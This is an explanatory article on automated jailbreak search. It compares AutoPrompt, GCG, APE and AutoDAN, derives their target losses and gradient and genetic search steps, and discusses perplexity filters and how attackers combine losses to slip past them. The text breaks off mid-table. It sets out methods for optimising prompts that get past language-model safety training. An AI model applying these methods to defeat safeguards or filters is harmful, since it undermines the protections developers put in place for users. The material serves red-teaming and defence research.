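# The cost of automated jailbreak search: AutoPrompt, AutoDAN and automatic prompt engineering compared, and the methods that make them faster

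## Prompt search as an optimisation problem

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose so that its owner learns about its weaknesses before an outsider does. With language models, this mostly means writing inputs, or prompts, that lead the model to behave in ways its developer tried to prevent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safety training and draws out a reply the model would otherwise refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. That can work, but *FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it takes a lot of labour, does not scale across models and tasks, and produces prompts that often stop working once the developer updates the system.

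*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes one form of automated red-teaming, in which a language model generates attacks and runs them against a target system. A more mathematical approach treats red-teaming as an optimisation problem whose variable is the text of the prompt. It defines a score for how close a prompt comes to producing the unwanted behaviour, then searches for the text with the best score.

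### Tokens, passes and access

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each entry a probability of coming next. Running the model once over a text to get these probabilities is called a forward pass. A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, with a forward pass for each token.

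A backward pass runs the calculation in reverse, from the output to the input, and yields a gradient, a set of numbers that measure how fast a chosen quantity would rise or fall if the input shifted slightly. It takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass under the accounting in *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms and competed with 33 published ones. An image can shift slightly, because a pixel can get a little brighter, but text changes only when one whole token is swapped for another. The gradient therefore only suggests which swaps might help, and the searcher still has to run the model on the changed text to check them. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the best-known gradient attack on chat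 models.

Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, which anyone who downloads an open model has. Black-box access gives only the model's outputs. Many commercial models offer only black-box access, which is why the survey *Recent advancements in LLM Red-Teaming* (2024) treats black-box attacks as a separate subject. Some methods fall between the two because they need no gradients but do need the probability that the model gives to a particular reply, which an interface that returns only text does not provide.

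### The target loss

The search needs a number to minimise, and that number should show how close each prompt comes to producing the unwanted reply. Running the target model (the model whose behaviour the search tries to change) and judging whether its reply is the unwanted one gives only a yes or a no. Early in a search nearly every answer will be no, so these results don't show which prompt came closest.

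The usual solution is to fix a reply in advance and measure how likely the target model is to give it. Write x for the request, y for the chosen reply and s for the text that the search may alter. Often s is a suffix, a string of tokens that follows the request. The target loss is then

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

and a lower loss means a likelier reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the logarithm turns the loss into a sum:

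L(s) = −log p(y₁ | x, s) − log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) − …

A made-up example shows how the loss can rank two suffixes that both fail. Suppose the request asks for the capital of France, and the chosen reply is "Good morning", two tokens the model would not normally produce there. With suffix A, the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.02, and "morning" a probability of 0.5 once "Good" is in place. The whole reply then has probability 0.01, and the loss (in natural logarithms) is 3.91 + 0.69 ≈ 4.61. With suffix B, the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60, so the reply has probability 0.06 and the loss is 2.30 + 0.51 = 2.81. The model will almost certainly still answer "Paris" with either suffix, so a yes-or-no judge would reject both, but the lower loss shows that B is the better one to continue from. Computing the loss takes only one forward pass over the request, suffix and reply together, because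 the model makes a prediction at every position.

Most of the loss in the example comes from the first token. This also happens in practice, and some attacks exploit it. *Claudini* mentions one, PGD (projected gradient descent), which by default gives the first target token five times the weight.

In a jailbreak search, y is normally only the agreeable opening of an answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *AutoDAN* that the right full answer to each forbidden request is hard to write in advance, and an answer written for one request would not suit the next, whereas a standard opening can be used for all of them. This assumes that a model which starts by agreeing will go on to answer the request.

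*Claudini* found that lower loss consistently went with higher success in attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Five attack algorithms had average losses of 1.23, 1.02, 0.91, 0.37 and 0.23 on forty held-out requests, and succeeded on 30%, 40%, 48%, 75% and 80% of them respectively. This is close to the best case for loss as a predictor of success, because the target was the classifier's complete verdict, so forcing that reply was the same as succeeding. A chat model can open with agreement and then refuse or produce nonsense, even when the loss on the opening is low.

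### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers therefore use the loss to guide the search but report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge decides that the attack worked. The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple rule. Zhao and colleagues use a rule that counts any reply without stock refusal phrases as harmful. This rule would count even pure gibberish as harmful, and they concede that it is imperfect.

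ASRs are often hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate normally counts successful requests, not successful attempts, so it depends heavily on the number of attempts per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that gave one method an ASR of 0.89 using the best of 392 sampled replies per request, and GCG an ASR of 0.31 using only one reply per request.

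Judges also introduce errors. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on the two systems, their expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires knowing how each paper counted successes.

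### Why nobody tries every suffix

Once the loss is defined, the simplest algorithm is to score every possible suffix and keep the one with the lowest loss. For a suffix of 20 tokens (the experiments in *Claudini* use 15, 20 and 30) and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰ possibilities, or about 1.3 × 10⁹⁰. Scoring them all at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10⁷³ years.

Trying every suffix is infeasible even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, which still leaves 10⁶⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. Choosing the best token for each position separately also fails, because a token's effect depends on its neighbours. Trying every single-token change to one suffix takes about 640,000 forward passes (20 positions times 32,000 tokens) and yields only one improvement. A search over ordinary instructions with no fixed length has no finite number of candidates, and *Large Language Models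 Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) calls that space "infinitely large".

Practical methods therefore search a tiny, well-chosen part of the space by repeatedly proposing, scoring and selecting prompts. The program starts with one or more prompts and proposes a batch of candidates, each a complete prompt or part of one. The methods differ most in how they generate these candidates. The program scores each candidate, usually with the target model itself, then selects the best and bases new candidates on them. It continues until the score is good enough or the budget runs out. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best possible prompt, and it can get stuck at a prompt that none of its proposed changes improves.

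### What AutoPrompt, APE and AutoDAN were for

AutoPrompt came out of research on what language models have learned. In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) studied masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text instead of continuing it. You can test such a model with a sentence that has a gap, but a clumsy sentence gets a poor answer even when the model has learned the fact, so a hand-written prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model has learned. Shin and colleagues used a program to search for a few "trigger" tokens that, placed next to the input, made the correct label more likely. With these tokens, RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% with a prompt the team wrote by hand. They note that the method extends to models that write from left to right, as chat models do, provided the blank comes at the end of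 the prompt. GCG later applied AutoPrompt's search to chat models.

Zhou and colleagues built Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) to spare people the trial and error of writing task instructions. The user supplies example inputs with their correct outputs, a language model suggests instructions that could have produced those outputs, and the program keeps the suggestion that scores best. The score can be the share of correct answers or the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the negative of the target loss. In one test, APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks.

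AutoDAN was designed as an attack from the start. Liu and colleagues wanted jailbreaks that read like normal prose. They objected that GCG produces gibberish, which a filter can catch by measuring how improbable the text is under a language model. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve fluent prompts from hand-written jailbreaks, and its fitness function is again the negative of the target loss.

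A research probe and an office tool can fairly be compared with a jailbreak because the score sets the purpose of each search. AutoPrompt's search becomes an attack if the correct label is replaced with a forbidden reply, with no other change to its logic. *Claudini* includes AutoPrompt among its 33 published baselines, marks it in a table as having no safety-specific components, and uses it as an attack without adaptation.

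Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence for APE-style optimisers in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*. They took three optimisers from DSPy, a software library for improving prompts on ordinary tasks, and set them to maximise a danger score between 0 and 1 that another language model assigned to the replies. The strongest of the three raised the average score of Qwen 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.79, and that of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 0.05 to 0.35. These optimisers build on the same idea as APE but are not APE itself. The same judge also scored both the search and the final results, and the researchers checked only 25 replies by hand, so part of the rise may come from prompts whose replies the judge overrates. A rise from 0.09 to 0.79 is still hard to explain entirely that way.

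AutoPrompt's results are accuracies on language tasks and AutoDAN's are attack success rates on chat models, so they can't be meaningfully compared. The computation is easier to compare, because all of these methods sample candidates and then evaluate each one. Zhao and colleagues group them for that reason, and apply the same speed-up, probe sampling, to all of them and to GCG.

### More than one AutoDAN

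AutoDAN takes its name from DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a series of hand-written role-play jailbreaks that users passed around from 2022. Liu and colleagues chose the name because their genetic algorithm generates prompts in the style of that series. The algorithm has two versions, AutoDAN-GA and the hierarchical AutoDAN-HGA.

In the same year, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the name *AutoDAN* for a quite different method, which is technically closer to AutoPrompt than to the other AutoDAN. It uses gradients and writes its suffix from left to right, one token at a time, balancing how much each token helps the attack against how naturally it follows the preceding words. They argue that editing a fixed-length string rarely produces readable text, because changing an early word can disrupt the meaning of everything after it. To choose each token, they make a rough shortlist and then evaluate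 the candidates exactly, as AutoPrompt and GCG do.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the same first author as the genetic algorithm but works differently. One language model writes attacks, another scores the target's replies, and a third summarises what helped and adds it to a library of strategies for later use. The method needs only text output from the target model.

Later papers have made the confusion worse. Cheng and colleagues call the Zhu method AutoDAN-STO, apparently after its "single token optimization" step, and cite AutoDAN-HGA and AutoDAN-Turbo under one reference number. They also class AutoDAN-HGA as black-box, although its fitness score depends on the target model's probabilities. Readers who see "AutoDAN" in a results table have to follow the citation to learn which method it is. In Zhao and colleagues' work on speeding up these searches, "AutoDAN" means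 the genetic algorithm.

### Why an evaluator cares about the cost

An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the search stopped too early, and the evaluator can tell these apart only by searching harder. Fixed lists of known jailbreaks take little compute to run, but Shamsi and colleagues warn that they probably understate the risk, since a real attacker adjusts the prompt after seeing the reply. *Claudini* argues that a claim of robustness is not credible until the defence has survived attacks that a person or program has tailored to it.

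Tailoring an attack requires a new search for each defence and each model, and often for each request. By Zhao and colleagues' timings, a standard 500-step run of plain GCG against Llama 2 7B takes about 77 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so a hundred separate requests would occupy it for more than five days. When the developer patches the model, the evaluator has to start again. Zhao and colleagues say this slowness motivated their work because it keeps researchers from fully exploring a model's safety. Compute budgets also shape research on attacks. In the GPT-OSS-Safeguard work, the agents in *Claudini* developed their algorithms with 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per trial, to keep the trials quick, and the final tests allowed 300 times as much.

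An evaluator with black-box access may run short of queries before computing power, because testing each candidate prompt requires a call to someone else's service. *Recent advancements in LLM Red-Teaming* cites 2023 work that uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones, to find varied failures within a limited number of calls.

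## AutoPrompt and GCG: choosing tokens by gradient

AutoPrompt and GCG use the gradient to guess which token swaps are worth trying, so they don't have to test every one. The idea is older than chat models. It comes from research on fooling text classifiers, and its first version swapped letters.

### HotFlip's letter swaps

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a neural network that read news items one character at a time and sorted them into four subjects. The attack searched for small typing changes that would make the network choose the wrong subject. In a story about the Soweto township, changing the last letter of "mood" changed the network's prediction from 57% "World" to 95% "Sci/Tech".

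To find that letter without trying them all, HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per character of the alphabet, where the entry for the character in use is 1 and the rest are 0. Swapping an "a" for a "b" subtracts 1 from the "a" entry and adds 1 to the "b" entry. The network can also process fractional values, such as half an "a" and half a "b", even though they never occur in text, so every entry has a gradient. One forward pass and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate how each possible swap at each position would change the loss.

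An attack usually needs several swaps. HotFlip finds them with beam search, which keeps the b most promising partial sets of swaps at each step instead of only the best one. Making r swaps takes on the order of b × r forward and backward passes. Scoring every swap exactly would multiply that by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. On more than 90% of the test items, the beam search found a change that made the network misclassify the text's subject with at least 90% confidence.

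Swapping words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the new word had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under those rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. AutoPrompt and GCG dropped the requirement to preserve meaning, which gives the search far more tokens to choose from but makes the resulting text hard to read.

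### The first-order estimate

A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Take one position in the prompt, and let e be the embedding of the token that stands there now. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the target loss L is a smooth function of e, and the backward pass gives its gradient, g. If a token w with embedding e_w takes the place of the current one, the new loss is

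L(e_w) = L(e) + (e_w − e) · g + R

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. R is the remainder. It comes from the curvature of the loss between the two embeddings, and its leading part grows with the square of the distance between them. The first-order estimate leaves R out:

estimated change in loss = (e_w − e) · g

Since e · g is the same for every replacement at this position, ranking the vocabulary requires only e_w · g for each token.

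HotFlip's one-hot vectors lead to the same ranking. An embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so by the chain rule the gradient for entry w of the one-hot vector is e_w · g. AutoPrompt's embedding gradients and GCG's one-hot gradients therefore produce identical token scores, although *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists them as a difference between the two methods.

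For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, one forward and one backward pass can estimate the effect of all 640,000 swaps. These estimates can be inaccurate because of R. The gradient describes the loss very close to the current embedding, but a swap jumps to another embedding that may be far away. Wu and colleagues attribute the inaccurate predictions in AutoPrompt and GCG to this distance.

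### A wrong estimate, worked by hand

Suppose that a toy model reads a one-word weather report, and that the target reply is "umbrella". The vocabulary consists of "fog", "sun" and "rain". Each embedding has two numbers, u and v, and the loss on "umbrella" is

L(u, v) = u² − 4u − v + 8

The report currently reads "fog", whose embedding is (1, 1), so the loss is 1 − 4 − 1 + 8 = 4. The gradient is (2u − 4, −1), which is (−2, −1) at "fog".

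"Sun" has the embedding (3, 0.5), a step of (2, −0.5) from "fog". The estimated change is (2 × −2) + (−0.5 × −1) = −3.5. "Rain" has the embedding (2, 2), a step of (1, 1), and its estimated change is −2 − 1 = −3.

| Token | Estimated loss | Actual loss | Actual probability of "umbrella" |
|---|---|---|---|
| fog (current) | – | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| sun | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| rain | 1.0 | 2.0 | 13.5% |

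The estimate ranks "sun" first, but swapping it in makes the target reply less likely than before. For this loss, R is exactly the square of the step in u, so the estimate is off by 4 for "sun" and by only 1 for "rain". A program can avoid this mistake by running the model on the two top-ranked tokens and choosing the one with the lower actual loss, which is "rain".

AutoPrompt and GCG therefore use the estimate only to shortlist tokens. A longer shortlist protects better against bad estimates, but every token tested from it requires a forward pass.

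Wu and colleagues chose a different remedy in their search for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model cannot reliably repeat. Their program considers only the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, where R should be small, and scores the best eight exactly. Among its first 1,000 guesses, it found about 10% more glitch tokens than the best earlier detector. The detectors it was compared with use patterns in the embeddings rather than a gradient, so the result doesn't show how much the restriction to near neighbours helped. In a suffix search, the same restriction would also exclude every useful token that is far from the current one.

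### Universal triggers

HotFlip ranked its changes by adding up estimates. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) added an exact check after the estimate. They also wanted a short string, or trigger, that causes the same mistake when placed in front of any input, which is more general than a typing error that works in one news story. The search therefore minimises the average loss over a dataset of inputs, using the average gradient over a batch at each step.

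The trigger starts as a repeated filler word such as "the". The program uses the first-order estimate to list the k best tokens for each position. It then runs a beam search over the positions from left to right, ranking partial solutions by their actual loss on the batch. Three words found this way cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, adding a single word in front of the second sentence cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where the first sentence implies the second.

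The classifiers in those two experiments were small, specialised networks that nobody had trained to resist attack. AutoPrompt took the search procedure from this work, since a string that has the same effect on any input can do more than cause mistakes.

### AutoPrompt step by step

Shin and colleagues kept the shared trigger but used it to make the model give the right answer. For film reviews, the prompt consists of the review, three to six trigger tokens and a blank for the model to fill. The same trigger tokens follow every review, and all start as placeholders.

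The program also needs a list of which words in the blank count as "positive" and which as "negative". It can choose these label words itself by training a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the blank, applying it to the representation of every word in the vocabulary, and keeping the highest-scoring words for each label. A label's probability is then the sum of the probabilities of its words.

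After that, the search repeats four steps:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on a batch of training reviews with the current trigger in place, and take the gradient at one trigger position.
2. Rank the whole vocabulary by the first-order estimate and keep the top k tokens. Shin and colleagues tried k = 10 and k = 100 for film reviews.
3. Put each of the k tokens into that position in turn, and compute the exact probability of the correct labels on a different batch of reviews. This takes k forward passes. Keep the best token.
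4. Measure the new prompt on development data that the first three steps never use.

The program returns the prompt that did best on the development data during the search, even if it wasn't the last one.

Steps 3 and 4 use fresh data because, with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, some will suit one batch of reviews by accident, and the gradient from that batch will rank them highly. A jailbreak search aimed at a single request doesn't need fresh data, because the suffix only has to work on that request. The problem returns when one suffix has to work on many requests.

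### What AutoPrompt achieved in 2020

RoBERTa scored 91.4% on the film reviews, which come from the SST-2 dataset, using the prompt found by the search. That compares with 85.2% for the hand-written prompt and 88.8% for a linear classifier trained on RoBERTa's internal representations. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, reached 96.7%. The search helped the smaller model BERT more, raising its score from 63.2% with the hand-written prompt to 82.3%.

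AutoPrompt's six-point gain over the manual prompt could come largely from better label words rather than from the triggers. The manual prompt used one word per label, "fantastic" and "terrible", while AutoPrompt could choose up to five. In tests by Shin and colleagues, going from one label word to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about ten points, and the number of trigger tokens made little difference.

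The second main test used SICK-E, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On a version with equal numbers of all three, RoBERTa scored 69.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, 49.4% for the linear classifier and 84.0% for a fine-tuned BERT. On the original version, where 56.7% of the pairs are neutral, RoBERTa scored 65.0% and the linear classifier 72.6%. Shin and colleagues explain that on unbalanced data the search often just made the most common label more likely.

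AutoPrompt was also good at drawing out facts. With one automatically found prompt per type of fact, BERT's first guess was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. AutoPrompt did little better than chance on two other datasets, one of paraphrases and one of entailment. Shin and colleagues call the method "sometimes brittle" and attribute this to its greedy search. These results all come from models with 110 million and 355 million parameters, far smaller than the chat models that GCG attacked three years later.

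### GCG draws candidates from every position

AutoPrompt picks a position and then looks for a better token there, while GCG considers replacements at all positions. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, point out that this is nearly the only change they made to AutoPrompt's search.

A single backward pass gives the gradient at every position, so GCG can shortlist k tokens for each one. It then creates B candidates by copying the current suffix and, in each copy, replacing the token at a random position with a random token from that position's shortlist. It computes the exact loss of every candidate, and the one with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix. With the settings in the paper (20 positions, k = 256 and B = 512), the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them. GCG doesn't compare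 the best candidate with the suffix it replaces, so the loss can go up from one step to the next.

Suppose that only two of the 20 positions currently have a swap that would help. If AutoPrompt picks positions at random, it wastes nine steps out of ten on the other 18. GCG tests about 26 candidates at each position in every step, so roughly 51 of its 512 candidates are at the two useful positions. However, it searches each position less thoroughly, since 26 random draws will miss most of a shortlist of 256.

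Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request. If the target were only a first word such as "Sure", the search could find a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke, and the model would agree to that instead.

### The original comparison

Zou and colleagues ran AutoPrompt and GCG against Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat with the same settings: 20 adjustable tokens, 500 steps, a batch of 512 candidates and shortlists of 256. The requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark they built for the paper. In one test the model had to produce an exact string. In the others it had to make a reasonable attempt at a request it would normally refuse, and deciding whether an attempt was reasonable sometimes took human judgement.

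| Test | Target model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string, a separate search for each of 100 strings | Vicuna 7B | 25% | 88% |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Request, a separate search for each of 100 requests | Vicuna 7B | 95% | 99% |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix found on 25 requests, tested on 100 new ones | Vicuna 7B | 98% | 98% |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 35% | 84% |

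The exact-string results are the most convincing, because success can be checked without a judge and gaps of 63 and 54 points on 100 strings are far too large to be chance. (One sentence in the paper gives GCG 55% on Llama 2, but the table has 57%.) GCG also reached a lower average loss on the strings than AutoPrompt, 0.1 against 0.5 on Vicuna and 0.3 against 0.9 on Llama 2. PEZ and GBDA, two other methods in the comparison that relax the choice of tokens into a continuous problem, did not produce a single exact string.

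The difference between the methods is less clear on requests. Vicuna was so easy to attack that both methods came close to 100%. On Llama 2 with separate searches, the gap was 11 points, which could be due to chance because there were only 100 requests.

The 49-point gap in the last row is much bigger, but each method contributed only one suffix per model, so we can't tell from the 100 test requests how much the outcome would vary if the search were run again. It might vary a lot. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG for a harmless purpose, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. They report that success depended heavily on the starting prompt, and that parallel searches often ended with very different losses. They therefore started from several prompts in parallel and took half of the swaps from the gradient and half from the model's own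 predictions of likely tokens.

On Llama 2, a single suffix for many requests succeeded on 84% of new ones, while suffixes tailored to individual requests succeeded on only 56%. This is surprising because tailoring should be easier. One possible reason is that a tailored suffix can lower the loss on one particular opening without weakening the model's tendency to refuse, and a suffix that has to work on 25 requests at once has less room to do that.

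The settings may also have been unequal. One position with a shortlist of 256 offers at most 256 different swaps. If AutoPrompt drew 512 candidates from it at each step, at least half were repeats, whereas GCG's draws from 5,120 swaps would almost all be distinct. Both methods would then have used the same number of forward passes, but AutoPrompt would have tested fewer distinct swaps. Zou and colleagues credit the difference in results to the choice of positions, and that may well be the main cause. A fairer test would have given AutoPrompt a longer shortlist or more steps.

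GCG nevertheless became the standard gradient attack. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, still chose it as the most representative attack of its kind. They ran it for 150 steps on 50 AdvBench requests, and it succeeded on 54% of them against a model built on Llama 2 7B and on 28% against one built on Llama 3 8B. These results can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures because the search was shorter and the judge was different.

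### Why the text is unreadable

The best trigger AutoPrompt found for RoBERTa on film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Some of the words relate to films, but they don't form a phrase. GCG's suffixes look similar but are longer.

The target loss does not measure how likely the suffix itself is. Few of the 256 tokens on a shortlist would fit the grammar of the words around them, and the search does not favor those few. Changing one token at a time makes readable text even harder to reach, because GCG can only get from one readable sentence to another if every garbled version in between has the lowest loss among the candidates at its step.

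The usual measure of how improbable a language model finds such text is perplexity, which *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines for a text of n tokens as

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)])

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Perplexity is the same calculation as the target loss, apart from the averaging and the exponential, but applied to the prompt instead of the reply.

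### Perplexity filters

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench requests without suffixes, so that all of these would pass. A second version splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and rejects it if any window's perplexity is too high.

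The windows are needed because a long prompt can mask the high perplexity of a short suffix. For example, if 180 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/20 each are followed by 20 suffix tokens with a probability of 1/8,000 each, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 36, which might well pass. A window containing only suffix tokens has a perplexity of 8,000.

Across five open chat models, at most 1% of the prompts with a GCG suffix passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed filter. Without a filter, GCG had a success rate of 79% on Vicuna 7B.

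Jain and colleagues found that the filters also rejected normal instructions, 6% on average for the plain filter and 9% for the windowed filter. They concluded that rejecting one harmless request in ten would be untenable, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of refusing them. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas had the same problem in 2023 and trained a separate classifier to reduce the false alarms.

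A small change can make harmless text look suspicious. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137 under the language model GPT-2, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as other sources of false alarms. The filter adds little computation, since a model already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes a prompt.

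An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the search. Jain and colleagues tried this by giving GCG a combined loss,

(1 − α) × target loss + α × perplexity loss

with several values of α. GCG could not bring both parts down together. At α = 0.1 nearly all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and with any larger α the attack stopped working. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten recovered some of the lost ground. At the same α, the success rate before filtering rose from 32% to 52%, and the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter rose from 17% to 32%.

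Jain and colleagues contrast this with attacks on images, where they would expect an optimiser to satisfy both parts of the loss quickly. They attribute the filter's success to the weakness of the text optimisers available in 2023, so that success does not guarantee that the filter would stop better ones. Zhu and colleagues' left-to-right search, from the same year, avoids the need to repair a garbled string.

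Perplexity filters offer little protection against readable attacks. In the Gemini tests, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a beam-search attack that produced gibberish, but poorly against one that produced readable prompts.

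## AutoDAN: breeding whole prompts with a genetic algorithm

AutoDAN works with larger pieces of text than GCG, which changes single tokens. It starts from prompts that already read well, swaps whole sentences between them, sometimes has a language model rewrite a prompt, and keeps the versions with the lowest target loss.

### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a fitness score, which is higher for better candidates. In each round, or generation, it picks parents at random, favoring the fitter ones (selection). It then combines parts of two parents into offspring (crossover) and makes small random changes to some of them (mutation). The offspring replace the old population, and the process repeats until a candidate is good enough or the algorithm reaches its generation limit.

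Crossover can combine the strengths of two candidates, while mutation adds material that neither parent had. Since both involve chance, they can also lose the best candidate found so far. Many genetic algorithms therefore copy a few of the fittest candidates unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism.

None of these steps needs a gradient. The usual weakness of genetic algorithms is premature convergence. Once near-copies of a few fit candidates fill the population, crossover has nothing new to combine, and the search stalls.

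### AutoDAN's population, fitness and selection

The first population consists of variants of one human-written jailbreak prompt. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 revise the prompt's words and sentence structure while keeping its meaning and length.

The fitness S of a prompt is the negative of its target loss, or log p(y | x, s) in the earlier notation. The program draws parents with a softmax over fitness:

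P(i) = exp(Sᵢ) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + …]

S is a log-probability, so exp(S) is the probability of the chosen reply. This means a prompt that makes the reply twice as likely is twice as likely to become a parent.

The fittest 10% of prompts pass to the next generation unchanged, and the drawn parents fill the other places. Each pair of parents exchanges sentences with probability 0.5, at up to five breakpoints, and a coin toss decides which child gets which parent's passage. GPT-4 then rewrites each offspring with probability 1%. The search ends when the target model's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, or after 100 iterations.

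### One generation, worked by hand

Suppose that the chosen reply is "Bonjour" and that the population consists of four sentences. The probabilities are invented.

| | Prompt | Probability of "Bonjour" | Fitness | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | You are a pilot from Boston, so say hello in French. | 0.10 | −2.30 | 50% |
| B | You are a waiter in Lyon, so greet the guest. | 0.06 | −2.81 | 30% |
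| C | You are a teacher in Leeds, so welcome the class. | 0.03 | −3.51 | 15% |
| D | You are a baker in Rome, so thank the customer. | 0.01 | −4.61 | 5% |

Elitism carries A over unchanged, which leaves three places. In this example, A can also be drawn as a parent, and the draws produce A, B and C.

A and B swap the text after the comma, just as AutoDAN's longer prompts swap text at sentence breaks. One child is "You are a waiter in Lyon, so say hello in French", with a probability of 0.60 and a fitness of −0.51. The other is "You are a pilot from Boston, so greet the guest", with a probability of 0.004 and a fitness of −5.52. D leaves no offspring, and C mutates without crossover into "You are a schoolteacher in Leeds, so welcome the pupils", with a probability of 0.02 and a fitness of −3.91.

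The best loss has fallen from 2.30 to 0.51 in one generation, and every prompt is still a proper sentence. Swapping one word at a time could have produced the better child only by going through intermediate phrases such as "a waiter from Boston".

### Word scores in the hierarchical version

The procedure described so far, AutoDAN-GA, shuffles sentences but rarely changes the words inside them. AutoDAN-HGA adds a search over words and runs five rounds of it for every round of sentence swapping.

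The program scores each word, except common words and proper nouns, by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it. It then averages this score with the word's score from the previous round. This step, called momentum, keeps one odd round from changing a word's score too much. The highest-scoring words may then replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.

In the example, "greet" scored −2.81 in the first generation, through B, and −5.52 in the second, through the Boston child, so its score with momentum is −4.17. "Welcome" scored −3.51 and then −3.91, which gives −3.71. The program would therefore rank "welcome" above "greet", although "greet" scored badly only because it ended up next to "Boston". In a larger population such accidents partly average out, but a word's score still depends on the words around it as much as on its own effect.

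The published pseudocode has an error here. It sets a synonym's chance of being used to its score divided by the sum of the scores. The scores are log-probabilities, which are negative, so the worst word gets the highest chance. A working program has to shift the scores above zero first.

### Probabilities but no gradients

AutoDAN never runs a backward pass on the target model, but it needs the model's probabilities to compute its fitness score, so text output alone is not enough. An interface that also returns the few most likely next tokens may still be insufficient, because the chosen opening is usually unlikely at the start of the search.

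Liu and colleagues therefore describe their setting as white-box. To attack closed models, they bred prompts on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. Cheng and colleagues write that AutoDAN-HGA measures fitness by word overlap between texts, which would need only text output, but this contradicts the loss function in the AutoDAN paper.

### The original results

Liu and colleagues bred a separate prompt for each of the 520 AdvBench requests on three open chat models. GCG had up to 1,000 steps per request and the same early-stopping rule as AutoDAN. The table shows success rates as judged by a list of refusal phrases and by GPT-4.

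| Target model | Judge | Human-written prompt | GCG | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA |
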